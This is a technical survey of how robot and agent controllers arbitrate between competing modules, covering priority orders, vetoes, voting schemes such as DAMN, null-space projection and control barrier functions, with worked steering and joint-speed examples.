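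The rule is harder to apply when the values are learned estimates of long-run reward, because an action's long-run value depends on the agent's later choices, which lower-ranked objectives will influence. *gTLO* (2022) describes an update that learns each objective separately, assuming that the agent will next take the best action for that objective. For Avoid, this would mean estimating safety as if Avoid were going to steer from then on. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) describes a version that restricts each objective to the actions that higher-ranked ones allow, but the top objective's estimates still don't account for what the lower ones will choose.

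Tercan and Prabhu show that the equation behind ordinary Q-learning, a standard method for learning such values, no longer holds under thresholds, so the method loses its guarantee of finding the best policy. They found that it fails on a common type of task, in which the main objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the route. For example, if many actions leave the goal reachable, they all pass the threshold, and a lower-priority objective can delay arrival at every step. Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly, without such value estimates.

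### Starvation and chattering

A low-ranked module may never act if the modules above it are always active, a problem called starvation. For example, an overcautious Avoid module that triggers near any object would keep Goal from ever steering in a crowded street. The drone controller had the same problem after its first repair, in which Biggar and colleagues moved the battery check ahead of the weather check. The verification software then found a run in which a low battery forced the drone to land and it never took off again, so it was safe but took no photograph. The design met all its requirements only after they added an action that made the drone climb again.

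Priority orders are also prone to chattering. As Colledanchise and Ögren describe in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a running action ends when its condition stops holding or a higher-ranked condition becomes true. If a condition flickers between true and false, the agent therefore keeps switching actions. Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020), in *A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations*, give the example of a robot that recharges when its battery is below 10 percent and otherwise works. Even with a perfect battery sensor, a little charging lifts the battery above 10 percent, the robot goes back to work, the level drops, and it returns to the charger.

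The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate levels to switch a module on and off, as on Attila. The recharging robot would start charging when its battery falls below 10 percent and continue until it is full. If sensor noise can shift a reading by one point either way, a gap of more than two points prevents noise alone from switching the module back and forth. But the gap must also be wide enough for the robot to do useful work between charges. Levels of 10 and 13 percent would be far enough apart to handle the noise, but the robot would return to the charger after using only three percent of its battery.

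Hysteresis adds memory, and Biggar and colleagues object to how designers often store it. At 50 percent charge, the robot may be working or charging, depending on what it did earlier. If a variable named "recharging" holds that information, the tree alone no longer shows what the robot will do or when the variable changes. Biggar and colleagues suggest placing a small state machine above the tree, with one state for charging and another for everything else. This keeps the same memory but lets a reader see it and the conditions that change it.

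A minimum run time also prevents chattering, by stopping a new module from taking over too early. However, it may delay a protective module, so an emergency stop needs an exemption. Paikan, Metta and Natale (2014), in *A Representation Of Robotic Behaviors Using Component Port Arbitration*, use a related delay for robots whose modules run on several computers. As with suppression, each message blocks lower-ranked connections to the same input for a fixed time. The arm therefore doesn't immediately return to its resting position if an object detector misses the object in one camera image.

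Neither hysteresis nor a run time cures starvation, because neither gives a low-ranked module a way to rise. Recomputing the priorities as the situation changes can cure it. For example, a charging module's priority could grow as the battery runs down until it passes all the others. Biggar and colleagues discuss a "utility node" for behaviour trees, which works like a fallback node but sorts its children by their current usefulness. Recomputing priorities weakens the original guarantee, since the top module keeps its place only until another's priority passes its own. It also brings back chattering if two priorities stay close together. And the designer must express every module's urgency on a common scale, which a fixed ranking doesn't require.

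### Vetoes, and what happens when they clash

A protective module can have a veto, which removes dangerous actions and leaves other modules to choose among the rest. In software agents the veto is often an action mask, a list that marks each action as allowed or forbidden. In the steering example, a mask that forbids every angle Avoid rates below 0 leaves −20, −10 and +20 in the open case, and Goal picks +20. The mask works like the threshold rule with Avoid's scores reduced to yes or no. Without the full scores, it can't identify the least bad action when every action fails, whereas the threshold rule can.

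For a physical robot, a separate monitor can check each command just before it reaches the motors. *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) adds such a monitor to a robot whose skills come in installable packages. The rules for what the robot may do are separate from the packages, so an operator can tighten the rules without changing any skill. In tests with a simulated seven-jointed arm, the monitor blocked every invalid action. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the design guarantees this result, because the monitor checks each action against fixed rules. The rules could still be incomplete. The whole system completed all its tasks in 100 randomized trials per condition, against 92 to 93 percent for execution in the style of two published systems, one of them based on behaviour trees. AEROS also replans and recovers from failures, so its higher success rate can't be attributed to the monitor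 alone.

A veto can also fail if it depends on the monitor sending messages, because a crashed monitor sends none. In an example from Paikan and colleagues, a collision detector sends the robot's arm no commands, but its messages block commands from every other module. If the detector crashed, the other modules could move the arm even with an obstacle in the way. A designer can avoid this by reversing the signal, so that the arm moves only while the detector sends an all-clear.

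Two vetoes may together forbid every action. Suppose that in the wall case one monitor forbids steering angles of 0, +10 and +20 because of the obstacle and the wall, and another forbids −20 and −10 because they lead into oncoming traffic, so no angle remains. The usual solution is a default action such as braking, but a safe default doesn't always exist. A drone in the air cannot simply stop, and the solar drone's battery and weather rules were compatible only because landing satisfied both.

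Without a safe default, the agent must break one of the vetoes, and under a ranking it breaks the less important one. More generally, Tercan and Prabhu aim to satisfy the longest possible run of requirements from the top of the list. An agent can find that run by starting with the most important requirement and adding the next one as long as all of them can be met together. They contrast this with an earlier method by Uchibe and Doya, which drops whichever constraint is most violated. That method could drop the most important requirement because the agent is furthest from meeting it.

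Averaging is a poor way to settle such a clash. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf and Musolesi, 2023) includes a rule that sets the probability of moving forward to 0 when there is lava ahead. When several rules apply, the system averages their probabilities. If another rule set it to 1, for instance because of a reward in that direction, the average would be 0.5, and the agent would have an even chance of moving into the lava. Wolf and Musolesi say that resolving such conflicts was not their main concern and that averaging was a simple choice. To work as a veto, a rule needs to be applied after all the averaging, to the final list of actions.

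### Which priority structures are modular?

Designers often call behaviour trees modular, and the term can be defined exactly. Biggar and colleagues translate rule lists, behaviour trees and decision trees into one kind of diagram. Each node is an action or a test, and each arrow leaving it is labelled with a value the node can return. For every decision, the agent begins at the single starting node and follows the arrows that match the returned values. When it reaches a node where no arrow matches, it carries out that node's action. All these structures are "reactive", meaning that the choice depends only on the current input.

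In such a diagram, a group of nodes is a module if it has one entrance and if any given value that leads out of the group always leads to the same next node, regardless of which member returned it. A module in this sense may contain one or several of the control modules discussed so far. It is similar to a function, whose calling program receives a result and doesn't depend on which line produced it.

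Biggar and colleagues derive a test from this definition. They divide the diagram into its largest modules, then keep dividing those until no module can be divided further. If every level is a simple chain, the structure is equivalent to a behaviour tree or a generalized version of one with more return values. Ordinary behaviour trees need at most two kinds of arrow, for Success and Failure, and rule lists need one. An algorithm can check all this in time that grows with the square of the number of nodes. The drone controller failed the test because part of it was not a chain, so no behaviour tree has the same structure.

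Biggar and colleagues prove that replacing a whole module affects the rest no more than replacing a single action. If the new module returns the same relevant values in the same situations, and guarantees at least what the old one did, the earlier proof of correctness still holds and the designer needs to check only the new module. This answers the complaint that small changes to a subsumption controller could force a complete redesign. But a new module inserted at the top of a priority list can take control in situations where others used to act, and the old proof doesn't cover what happens then.

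The result also applies only to reactive structures, and preventing chattering usually requires memory. In the expressiveness paper, Biggar and colleagues show that behaviour trees without stored variables cannot reproduce every state machine, even with the same actions and conditions. Adding stored variables makes all the structures they compare equally powerful, but it also makes the diagrams harder to read. A designer who wants both hysteresis and readability has to keep the memory in a few visible places.

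### Robots that arbitrate by priority in 2025 and 2026

Some robots whose scripts come from language models still use priority. Moskovskaya and Moscowsky (2025), in *Robot Guide with Multi-Agent Control and Automatic Scenario Generation with LLM*, describe MENTOR-1, a robot with movable arms and face that gives tours of a robotics laboratory. A language model writes a talk about each exhibit and inserts tags for gestures and expressions. The tags set when an action starts but not when it ends, so two actions often need the same arm or the head at once. Earlier versions used simpler rules. Always choosing the newest action made the movements jerky, and always choosing the oldest left the robot still for too long.

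The new controller gives every action a priority and every body part its own software agent. These agents form a hierarchy, so an action involving both arms can cancel a less important one involving a single arm. A new action replaces the current one only if its priority is strictly higher, so ties go to the current action. If the current action is long-running and more than 75 percent complete, the new one must wait even if its priority is higher. The controller doesn't resume interrupted gestures, because a late gesture would no longer match the speech. Starvation does little harm here, since a gesture such as a wave is useful only briefly.

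Moskovskaya and Moscowsky compared this controller with one that added a single expression and a single other action to each sentence and gave the newest action priority. Over 13 scenarios, interrupted actions fell from an average of 0.92 per scenario to 0.23, or from about twelve in total to three. The number of actions per scenario rose from 16.8 to 25.3, and the right hand was idle 74 percent of the time instead of 89 percent. These results are encouraging, but the numbers are small. A controller that ignores requests of equal or lower priority is bound to interrupt less, and the results don't include how many requests it ignored. About three quarters of the additional actions were default ones, such as returning to a neutral pose. The researchers also didn't ask visitors which version they preferred.

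In MENTOR-1, engineers set up the priority scheme and the language model only supplies the actions. In *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models*, Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) had a language model write the priorities as well, using a scripting language called Playful. Each line of a Playful script states an action and its conditions, and the robot evaluates all the lines continuously. When two actions need the same part of the robot, such as the head, the one with higher priority gets it. Actions that need different parts can run at the same time, so a robot can wave at a visitor while driving to its charger. The order of the lines doesn't matter, and a script can recompute priorities as the surroundings change, for example to decide which of several people to look at.

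The model, Claude Opus 4.6, had no training on Playful. It received a description of the language, a tutorial and the programming interface of Pepper, a humanoid robot. From a few sentences it then wrote one program that greets visitors and another that patrols a spot and turns people away. Both worked whether or not the model also received a short list of expert guidelines, but the guidelines changed where it put the decisions:

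| Measure | With guidelines | Without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities set in the script | 56 | 20 |
| Decision elements in the script | 76 | 40 |
| Decision elements in the Python code | 19 | 41 |
| Share of the patrol program's Python code reused from the greeter | 61% | 15% |

Without guidelines, the model tended to put the choice between actions in ordinary program code. The robot might behave the same way, but a person reading the script could no longer tell which action would win, losing one of the main advantages of a priority order. One guideline therefore requires safety constraints to appear in the script. Another is a warning that control switches abruptly when two changing priorities cross, which is how recomputed priorities cause chattering. Berenz and colleagues tested only two simple behaviours and measured the structure of the programs, not how often Pepper chose the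 wrong action. Their results show that a language model can write a readable priority scheme, but not how reliably it ranks the actions.

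## When does voting or blending work better than picking one module?

A subsumption wire and a priority order both pass on one module's command and drop the others. Rosenblatt and Payton (1989), in *A fine-grained alternative to the subsumption architecture for mobile robot control*, objected that this makes useful information inside each behaviour unavailable to the rest of the system. This is why suppression and strict priority both missed the compromise at +20 in the open case of the steering example, although the two modules' combined ratings favoured it.

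Rosenblatt and Payton addressed this by breaking each behaviour into many small units, each of which turns a set of input activations into one output activation. A behaviour added later can connect to any of these units, so it has complete access to the internal state of earlier ones. For example, if an obstacle behaviour has one unit per steering angle, a goal behaviour can add its own activation to each. But this access also means that a change inside one behaviour can disturb another. Rosenblatt's later architecture, DAMN, kept each behaviour's ratings of the possible actions visible but hid the rest of its internal state.

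Their argument supports having modules share their ratings of possible commands, which not every form of command fusion does. Vector sums and weighted blends use only each module's preferred command, while fuzzy rules and voting also use its ratings of the alternatives.

### Adding vectors

In Kaminka's slides, a potential field treats the robot as a particle and each behaviour as a force acting on it. The combined force determines the robot's movement, as it did in the Avoid module of Brooks's robot Allen. Arkin (1989), in *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, applied a similar idea to modules called motor schemas. Each schema produces one vector for the robot's current position. The vector's direction is a heading, and its length is the strength of the demand. The controller multiplies each vector by a gain chosen by the designer, adds the results and sends the sum to the motors.

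A typical obstacle schema has no effect beyond a distance S and grows stronger as the robot approaches. For an obstacle of radius R whose centre is at distance d, with gain G, the length of the vector is

G × (S − d) / (S − R), for R < d ≤ S

With R = 1 metre and S = 5 metres, the push is a quarter of G at 4 metres and three quarters of G at 2 metres.

Vector sums take little computation, and a small change in a sensor reading changes the command only slightly, whereas a priority order can jump from one module's command to another's. Vector sums work well when every heading between the modules' preferred ones is safe, as when one module keeps a robot in the middle of a wide corridor and another steers it gently toward a door.

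Adding vectors fails in the steering example. The Goal module's first choice is +10 degrees and the Avoid module's is −20, so two vectors of equal length add up to a heading of −5 degrees, nearly straight at the obstacle. Changing the gains can only move the heading between −20 and +10, so no choice of gains can reach the compromise at +20.

Vectors can also cancel, which left Allen standing in front of a wall. Designers of motor-schema controllers often add a schema that produces small random vectors, which can push a robot off a balance point. In a dead end, though, the other vectors may bring it back.

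### Blending two controllers with a learned weight

A weighted blend of two steering commands has the same limits as a vector sum. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel tried to compensate for them by learning when to change the weight. In their simulated race car, a small neural network sets α, the gap-follower's share of the command, from ten numbers, including the car's speed, the curvature of the racing line ahead, the clearance in front, and the distance and relative speed of the other car. They trained the network by reinforcement learning for 1.2 million steps on one track and tested it on another. They rewarded progress and completed passes, and penalized collisions, small clearances and abrupt changes in α.

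The blend applies only when the way ahead has been blocked for some time and another car is close. Otherwise α is zero and the line-follower drives alone. The car therefore uses command selection on the open track and command fusion during encounters.

With normal sensing, the car overtook a slower one in 10 of 10 runs. A sampling planner, which predicts the result of 9 to 17 fixed steering angles over the next 0.8 seconds and picks the one that scores best, succeeded in 9 of 10. Its one failure was a timeout, not a collision. If the two controllers were equally reliable, a single failure in the twenty runs would be the planner's half the time, so this result is almost no evidence of which is better.

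The tests with faulty sensing are more informative. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel added noise to the laser scanner, delayed its scans by 200 milliseconds and dropped 30 percent of them. They then inserted false readings of an object 10 centimetres ahead into 0, 20 or 40 percent of the scans, with 30 runs at each level. As false readings increased, the blend's rate of safe success fell more slowly than the planner's. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel suggest that false readings make the planner reject good paths as blocked, while the network relies on summary measures that a few bad laser beams affect less.

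Even so, the study cannot show that blending was responsible. It covers a single overtaking scenario and does not compare the blend with switching between the two controllers or using either one alone. Switching to the gap-follower during encounters might have worked as well. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel also acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of the smoothing, the rule for when α applies and the emergency stop. They do not report how often α took intermediate values, so it is unclear how much blending took place.

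### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy control uses rules whose conditions can be partly true. In the rule "if an obstacle is near on the left, turn right", an obstacle two metres away might count as near to a degree of 0.7. The controller evaluates all the rules at once and supports each rule's conclusion to the degree that its condition holds. It then merges these conclusions into one curve showing the degree of support for every possible direction. The last step, called defuzzification, turns the curve into a single command.

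Yen and Pfluger's robot merged its curves by keeping the smaller of two values for each direction. In the open case of the steering example, the smaller of Goal's and Avoid's values is −0.5 at −20 degrees, 0 at −10, −1 at 0 and +10, and 0.6 at +20, so the best angle is +20, the compromise. In the wall case, the value at +20 drops to −1 and the best angle becomes −10, where Goal's value is 0 and Avoid's is 0.3. The vehicle then passes closer to the obstacle than it would at Avoid's highest-rated angle, but it doesn't turn as far from its destination.

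Under the smaller-value rule, a high rating from one module can't offset a low rating from another. An angle that Avoid rates at −1 stays at −1 however highly Goal rates it, and adding more modules can never raise it. This gives every module something close to a veto, including unimportant ones. A module that rates angles only for smooth steering could block a necessary swerve by rating it at −1.

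Defuzzification can still lose the benefit if it uses the centre of mass, the method that Yen and Pfluger rejected. When the open-case values are rescaled from 0 to 1, the normal range for fuzzy degrees, the centre of mass is at about +4 degrees, which steers the vehicle toward the obstacle.

### How DAMN counts votes

Voting applies the same idea to a list of candidate actions, but adds up the ratings. The best-known form in robotics is DAMN, the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation. Its steering arbiter uses a fixed list of turns, from hard left to hard right, each of which would take the vehicle along a different arc. Every module votes on every arc, from −1 (against) to +1 (in favor).

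The obstacle module checks each arc against the list of obstacles it receives. It votes for clear arcs and against arcs that lead to a collision, most strongly when the impact is close. It votes more mildly against arcs that narrowly miss an obstacle. The goal module gives its highest vote to the turn that points toward the destination, and its votes taper off on either side in a bell curve. ALVINN, a neural network that steers along roads from camera images, already had one output for each of many turns, so its designers only had to resample those outputs to fit DAMN's list.

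A route planner can vote too. For each arc, it looks up w, the cost of reaching the goal from a point a fixed distance along that arc. Its vote is

(w_max − w) / (w_max − w_min)

where w_max and w_min are the highest and lowest costs among the arcs. The cheapest arc gets 1 and the most expensive gets 0. If the goal is unreachable from an arc, the vote is −1. The planner takes part in each decision instead of handing down a path that lower modules must follow. One weakness is that the formula stretches small differences. If the costs from two arcs are 500 and 501, their votes are still 1 and 0.

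The modules run at their own speeds. A reflex might vote ten times a second and a planner once every ten seconds. In each cycle, the arbiter takes the latest votes from every module and computes a total for each arc a:

V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is module i's vote, and wᵢ is its weight, which the user sets. The arbiter scales the weights to add up to 1, smooths the totals across neighbouring arcs and finds the highest. It then fits a parabola through that total and the ones on either side, and sends the parabola's peak to the vehicle. This avoids jerky jumps between the listed turns, but the smoothing also lowers the total for a narrow safe gap between two blocked arcs.

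In one illustration, the two modules prefer curvatures (the inverse of the turning radius) of 0.040 and 0, which is straight ahead. The vote total is highest at 0.035, and the final command is 0.033. The result resembles a weighted average because the two bell curves overlap. Two equal bell curves merge into one peak midway between them if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. If the centres are farther apart, there are two peaks, and the arbiter picks the higher one. Voting therefore blends similar preferences and selects between very different ones, which avoids the crash that averaging causes.

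DAMN also implements some remedies for chattering as votes. One auxiliary module votes for the vehicle's current heading, and another votes against turns opposite to the current one. These votes discourage changes of direction without forbidding them, so a strong vote from the obstacle module can still outweigh them.

### What the weights decide

With equal weights, adding the values in the steering example gives these totals. (Scaling the weights to add up to 1 would halve every total and leave the order unchanged.)

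| Steering angle (degrees) | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, open case | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Total, wall case | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |

In the open case, +20 wins with 1.3, although it is neither module's first choice. In the wall case, −20 wins narrowly. The choice of weights affects the two cases very differently:

| Avoid's share of the weight | Open case | Wall case |
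|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | +20 | +10, hits the obstacle |
| 0.50 | +20 | −20 |
| 0.75 | +20 | −20 |
| 0.90 | −20 | −20 |

In the open case, any value of Avoid's share between about 0.16 and 0.80 produces the compromise. In the wall case, the vehicle hits the obstacle if the share is below about 0.43. An engineer who set the weights by testing in open space could easily choose 0.35, which works there but causes a collision in the wall case.

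DAMN's developers found the architecture fairly insensitive to its weights. The vehicle reached its goals without collisions when the obstacle and goal modules had weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and again with 0.9 and 0.1. This is consistent with the steering example, where both settings are safe in both cases. But both settings gave the obstacle module at least three times the goal module's weight, so the test did not cover the range where trouble is likely.

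Adding modules can also push the weights into that range. Suppose a designer adds a third module that rates every angle as Goal does, and gives all three equal weight. Avoid's share drops to a third, and in the wall case the vehicle steers into the obstacle, even though nobody meant to make Avoid less important. A priority order with Avoid at the top would be unaffected. DAMN lets a designer add a module without rewriting the others, as Brooks wanted, but someone must recheck the weights each time. A separate mode manager can change the weights during a mission, or switch a module off by setting its weight to zero.

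Voting also needs a common scale for the modules' ratings, which a priority order can do without.

### Speed, maps and tests on vehicles

DAMN originally derived the vehicle's speed from the vote total for the winning turn. A later version has a separate speed arbiter. Each speed module sets a maximum speed, and the arbiter chooses the lowest maximum, which satisfies every limit. This method needs no weights, because each module allows any speed below its maximum.

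Separating speed from steering creates the problem of "package deals" that Kaminka warned about. DAMN partly addresses this by giving many speed modules the chosen turn as an input. A module that prevents tipping over also votes against turns that are too tight for the current speed. On level ground, the maximum safe curvature falls with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed cuts it to a quarter. But a tight turn that would be safe after braking may lose the vote because the vehicle is still going fast. If modules voted on pairs of turn and speed, the arbiter could find that option, but it would have to compare many more candidates.

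Rosenblatt's 1997 thesis also describes a scheme in which modules rate the utility of possible states of the world, such as positions near the vehicle, instead of voting on actions. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation*, the arbiter keeps these utilities in a local map and evaluates possible actions within it. For example, one module might mark a ditch as bad and another mark the ground beside a road as good. The arbiter would then work out which places each arc passes through and choose the arc with the best result.

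Rating places on a map instead of steering commands helps when information is old. A vehicle moving at 3 metres a second travels 30 metres between votes from a planner that runs every ten seconds. By then, the planner's last vote for "soft left" describes an arc starting from where the vehicle used to be, while a rating attached to a ditch still applies. However, the arbiter must predict how the vehicle moves, and an error in the vehicle's estimated position shifts every rating on the map.

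Researchers used DAMN on several mobile robots for road following, cross-country driving, following mapped routes and remote control. Under remote control, the operator's commands became votes, so the obstacle module could still vote against them. Langer, Rosenblatt and Hebert (1994), in *A Behavior-Based System for Off-Road Navigation*, describe a related system that drove one kilometre through unmapped terrain. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *A Reactive System for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* describes a one-kilometre loop at about 3 metres a second. The range of uses is good evidence that voting can combine modules from separate projects. The drives don't show that voting works better than picking one module, because nobody ran the same modules on the same ground under a priority order.

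### How much do compromise actions gain?

Frederick Crabbe directly measured the benefit of compromise in a paper in *Modeling Natural Action Selection* (Bryson, Prescott and Seth, 2005). A simulated agent moves one unit per time step, in any direction, toward a target worth 100. A predator near the route can strike when the agent is within 20 units, and a strike is worth −100. At each step, the target or the predator may disappear. In Tyrrell's terms, reaching the target is a prescriptive goal and staying away from the predator is a proscriptive one.

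Crabbe computed the nearly optimal move from every point on a grid, working outward from the target, and compared these moves with simple strategies. "Direct" ignores the predator. "Max goal" heads for the target until it enters the danger zone, then runs directly away until it is out. "Skirt" also heads for the target but moves along the edge of the zone instead of entering it. The results cover 200 starting points and many settings for how long the target and the predator stay.

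| Starting points | Gain of optimal over max goal | Gain of optimal over skirt |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.6% | 0.1% |
| Across the danger zone from the target | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| Inside the danger zone | 26.2% | 0.01% |

(The paper's text gives the first figure as 26 percent.) Direct was less than half as good as the other strategies.

Max goal is the simplest form of command selection, and it performs badly because it chatters. The agent crosses the edge of the zone, flees, turns back and crosses again, which makes its path much longer. Skirt almost eliminates this. It is very close to the threshold rule from the previous section, in which Avoid marks the acceptable actions and Goal chooses among them. That step produces the large gain, and weighing the two goals more finely adds about a thousandth.

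Unexpectedly, the optimal compromises appeared mainly on the far side of the danger zone, where an agent still out of danger does better to start curving round it early. Inside the zone, when the predator was likely to stay, the best move was usually to flee directly and ignore the target. A scheme that activates its avoidance module only near a hazard would miss these early compromises.

The case for compromise is no stronger when both goals are prescriptive, as when a cat stalks two birds and either may fly off. Crabbe summarizes earlier simulations in which the optimal compromise did only slightly better than the best strategy of pursuing one target. The other known compromise strategies did worse than choosing the target with the highest expected value. Some animals take a path between two targets, but Crabbe suggests that crickets and frogs may do this because they hear two calls as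 one sound from the middle. A goose that trembles when a person offers it food is activating the muscles for feeding and recoiling at the same time, which may be one of its least useful responses.

These results cover one target, one predator and an agent that knows all the probabilities, not a robot with poor sensors among many obstacles. They still set a demanding standard for voting schemes, because even perfect weights would have gained almost nothing over skirt in Crabbe's world, and badly chosen weights could easily do worse.

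Crabbe suggests that compromising between movements helps little because the compromise is too similar to the alternatives, and that compromising between larger plans helps more. Suppose an agent needs food and water. Good food is in one place and good water in another, each worth 10 points, and travelling to both subtracts 12. A third place has poorer food and water, worth 7 points each, but travelling there subtracts only 4. The third place yields 14 − 4 = 10 points, while the two trips yield 20 − 12 = 8. A food module and a water module that vote on destinations can select the third place, while averaging their preferred headings might lead the agent nowhere useful. Crabbe had not tested this hypothesis in 2005, and *Compromise strategies for action selection* (2011) still presents it as a hypothesis, alongside the finding that compromise had a "surprisingly small benefit" in the experiments.

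The steering example suggests that how easily a decision can be corrected matters as well as its level. Turns of +20 and −20 are both low-level commands, but they take the vehicle round opposite sides of the obstacle, the first toward its destination and the second away from it. In Crabbe's open plane, an agent can correct a slightly poor heading at the next step, but a vehicle that has gone round the wrong side of a long obstacle may have to drive all the way back.

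## Can a lower-priority task run without disturbing a higher one?

A priority order discards the lower modules' commands, and a vote can let those commands outweigh the protective module's. A robot with more joints than its main task requires can instead run a second task alongside it. Many robot arms can swing the elbow without moving the hand, as a person can with a hand resting on a table. One module can then hold the hand still while another moves the elbow away from an obstacle.

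Control engineers call each module's objective a task, and the motions that don't affect a task make up its null space. Null-space projection removes the part of a lower-ranked module's command that would affect the higher-ranked task, then adds the rest to the higher-ranked module's command.

### The projection in numbers

The calculation starts from the Jacobian, a table of numbers that converts joint speeds into the speed of whatever the task controls. For a robot arm, *ToMPC* (2026) writes this as

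V = J q̇

where q̇ lists the joint speeds, V is the velocity of the hand and J is the Jacobian. J has a row for each quantity in the task and a column for each joint. Its entries change with the arm's posture, so the controller keeps recomputing them.

Suppose an arm has two joints and a task controls one quantity, the height of the hand. In the current posture, turning the first joint by one degree raises the hand 0.6 centimetres, and turning the second by one degree raises it 0.8 centimetres, so J = (0.6, 0.8). The first module must raise the hand at 1 centimetre per second. Many pairs of joint speeds would do this, and the pseudoinverse, J# = J'(JJ')⁻¹, gives the pair with the smallest sum of squares (J' is J with its rows and columns swapped). Here JJ' is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the joint speeds are 0.6 and 0.8 degrees per second.

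A second module's command is to turn the first joint at 1 degree per second, or (1, 0). Simply adding the two commands gives (1.6, 0.8), and the hand rises at 1.6 centimetres per second, which is 60 percent too fast. To prevent this, the controller multiplies the second command by the projector

N = I − J#J

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a command unchanged, and J#J picks out the part that affects the task. If the task depends on a single direction v of length 1, this simplifies to N = I − vv'. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the steps are:

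1. Measure how far the command points along v: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.
2. Subtract that much of v: (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).
3. Add the first module's command: (0.6, 0.8) + (0.64, −0.48) = (1.24, 0.32).

The hand now rises at 0.6 × 1.24 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 1 centimetre per second, as the first module requires. The table repeats the calculation for other commands.

| Second module's command | After projection | Total joint speeds | Hand rises at |
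|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) | (1.24, 0.32) | 1 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.64, 0.48) | (−0.04, 1.28) | 1 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

The command (0.8, −0.6) lies entirely in the null space, so projection leaves it unchanged. The command (−0.6, −0.8) would lower the hand as fast as the first module raises it. Projection removes this command completely, because no joint motion can raise and lower the hand at once. The two actions are incomposable, so projection gives the same result here as strict priority.

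In the table's first row, the first joint turns at 1.24 degrees per second, although the second module commanded 1, because the first module's motion already turned that joint at 0.6. *Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, by Escande, Mansard and Wieber, describes the standard correction, which first subtracts what the higher-ranked motion already achieves. The second task then requires only another 0.4. The smallest null-space motion that supplies it is (0.4, −0.3), for a total of (1, 0.5), and both tasks are achieved at exactly the required speeds.

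### How many tasks fit

Every task uses up some of the robot's freedom of movement. Fixing the position and orientation of a hand takes six quantities, so an arm with seven joints has only one independent motion left. *Task Hierarchical Control via Null-Space Projection and Path Integral Approach* (2025) points out that adding further tasks is useless once the higher-ranked ones have used all the freedom, because the added tasks' commands project to zero. A low-ranked module can therefore have no effect on the robot's motion even though its command enters the calculation in every cycle.

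The vehicle in the steering example has only one degree of freedom, its steering angle. If Avoid ranks first, it uses that degree of freedom, and Goal's command projects to zero. The vehicle then steers at −20 in both cases, as it does under strict priority.

With three or more tasks, how the controller combines the projections matters. Suppose the top task depends on the direction (1, 0) and the second on (0.71, 0.71). Together they determine the motion of both joints, so a third command should have no effect. If the third command is (0, 1), projecting it for the second task gives (−0.5, 0.5), and projecting that result for the top task gives (0, 0.5). This doesn't affect the top task, but it disturbs the second. The controller can avoid this by stacking the Jacobians of all the higher-ranked tasks into one matrix and computing a single projector from it. In this example that projector is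 zero, so the third command has no effect.

In *Stability analysis for the Null-Space-based Behavioral control for multi-robot systems*, Antonelli, Arrichiello and Chiaverini analysed both versions for teams of mobile robots whose behaviours are computed separately and then merged. They prove that, with the stacked projector, the errors of any number of tasks shrink to zero if each new task is independent of all the ones above it. If the controller projects for one task at a time, the errors of three tasks shrink to zero only under a stricter condition, and no simple condition covers more than three tasks. Either version can control a team's average position and its spread together, since robots can move apart without shifting their average. Such proofs are rare for behaviour-based robots, but this one assumes fixed targets and treats each robot as a point that can move in any direction.

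### Limits instead of targets

Projection suits tasks with a target, such as a hand height. Protective modules usually have a limit instead, such as a minimum distance from a wall, and any distance above the minimum is equally acceptable. In *Integration of Reactive, Torque-Based Self-Collision Avoidance Into a Task Hierarchy*, Dietrich, Wimböck and colleagues (2012) explain that a limit that is always active takes up degrees of freedom that other tasks could use, even far from any collision. Activating the limit only near a collision avoids this problem but makes the command change abruptly.

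A control barrier function avoids the jump by tightening the limit gradually. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h of the robot's state that is zero or more when the robot is safe. They then require that

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the edge of the safe region, but more and more slowly as h shrinks. At the edge, h can no longer fall.

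For example, a vehicle driving toward a wall might have to stay at least 1 metre away. At distance d, h = d − 1, and the rate of change of h is minus the speed. If α(h) is h per second, the speed may be at most d − 1 metres per second. This allows 4 metres per second at a distance of 5 metres, 1 at 2 metres and 0 at 1 metre. If a sensor error has let the vehicle get to half a metre from the wall, the rule requires it to back away at 0.5 metres per second or faster.

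The controller then picks the permitted command closest to the one the other modules proposed. It finds this command by solving a quadratic program, which minimizes a sum of squares subject to linear limits. If Goal's command is 3 metres per second, it passes unchanged at a distance of 5 metres and is reduced to 1 metre per second at 2 metres. The barrier thus works like a veto that replaces a forbidden command instead of only blocking it. Ames and colleagues prove that a vehicle that starts in the safe region stays there if the equations describe its motion correctly. The example assumes a vehicle that can change speed instantly, and a heavy one would need a condition that accounts for braking.

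### What happens when the limits cannot all be met

Suppose the vehicle is 2 metres from the wall, so it may go no faster than 1 metre per second, but a truck approaching from behind requires it to go at least 2. No speed satisfies both limits, so the quadratic program has no solution. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Maithani, Arab and colleagues, 2025) proves that such states exist for a robot arm near a person, even when the arm is still safe at that moment. Motor limits can cause the same problem. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that designers can run in advance to find where a solution exists, but only for systems with linear equations.

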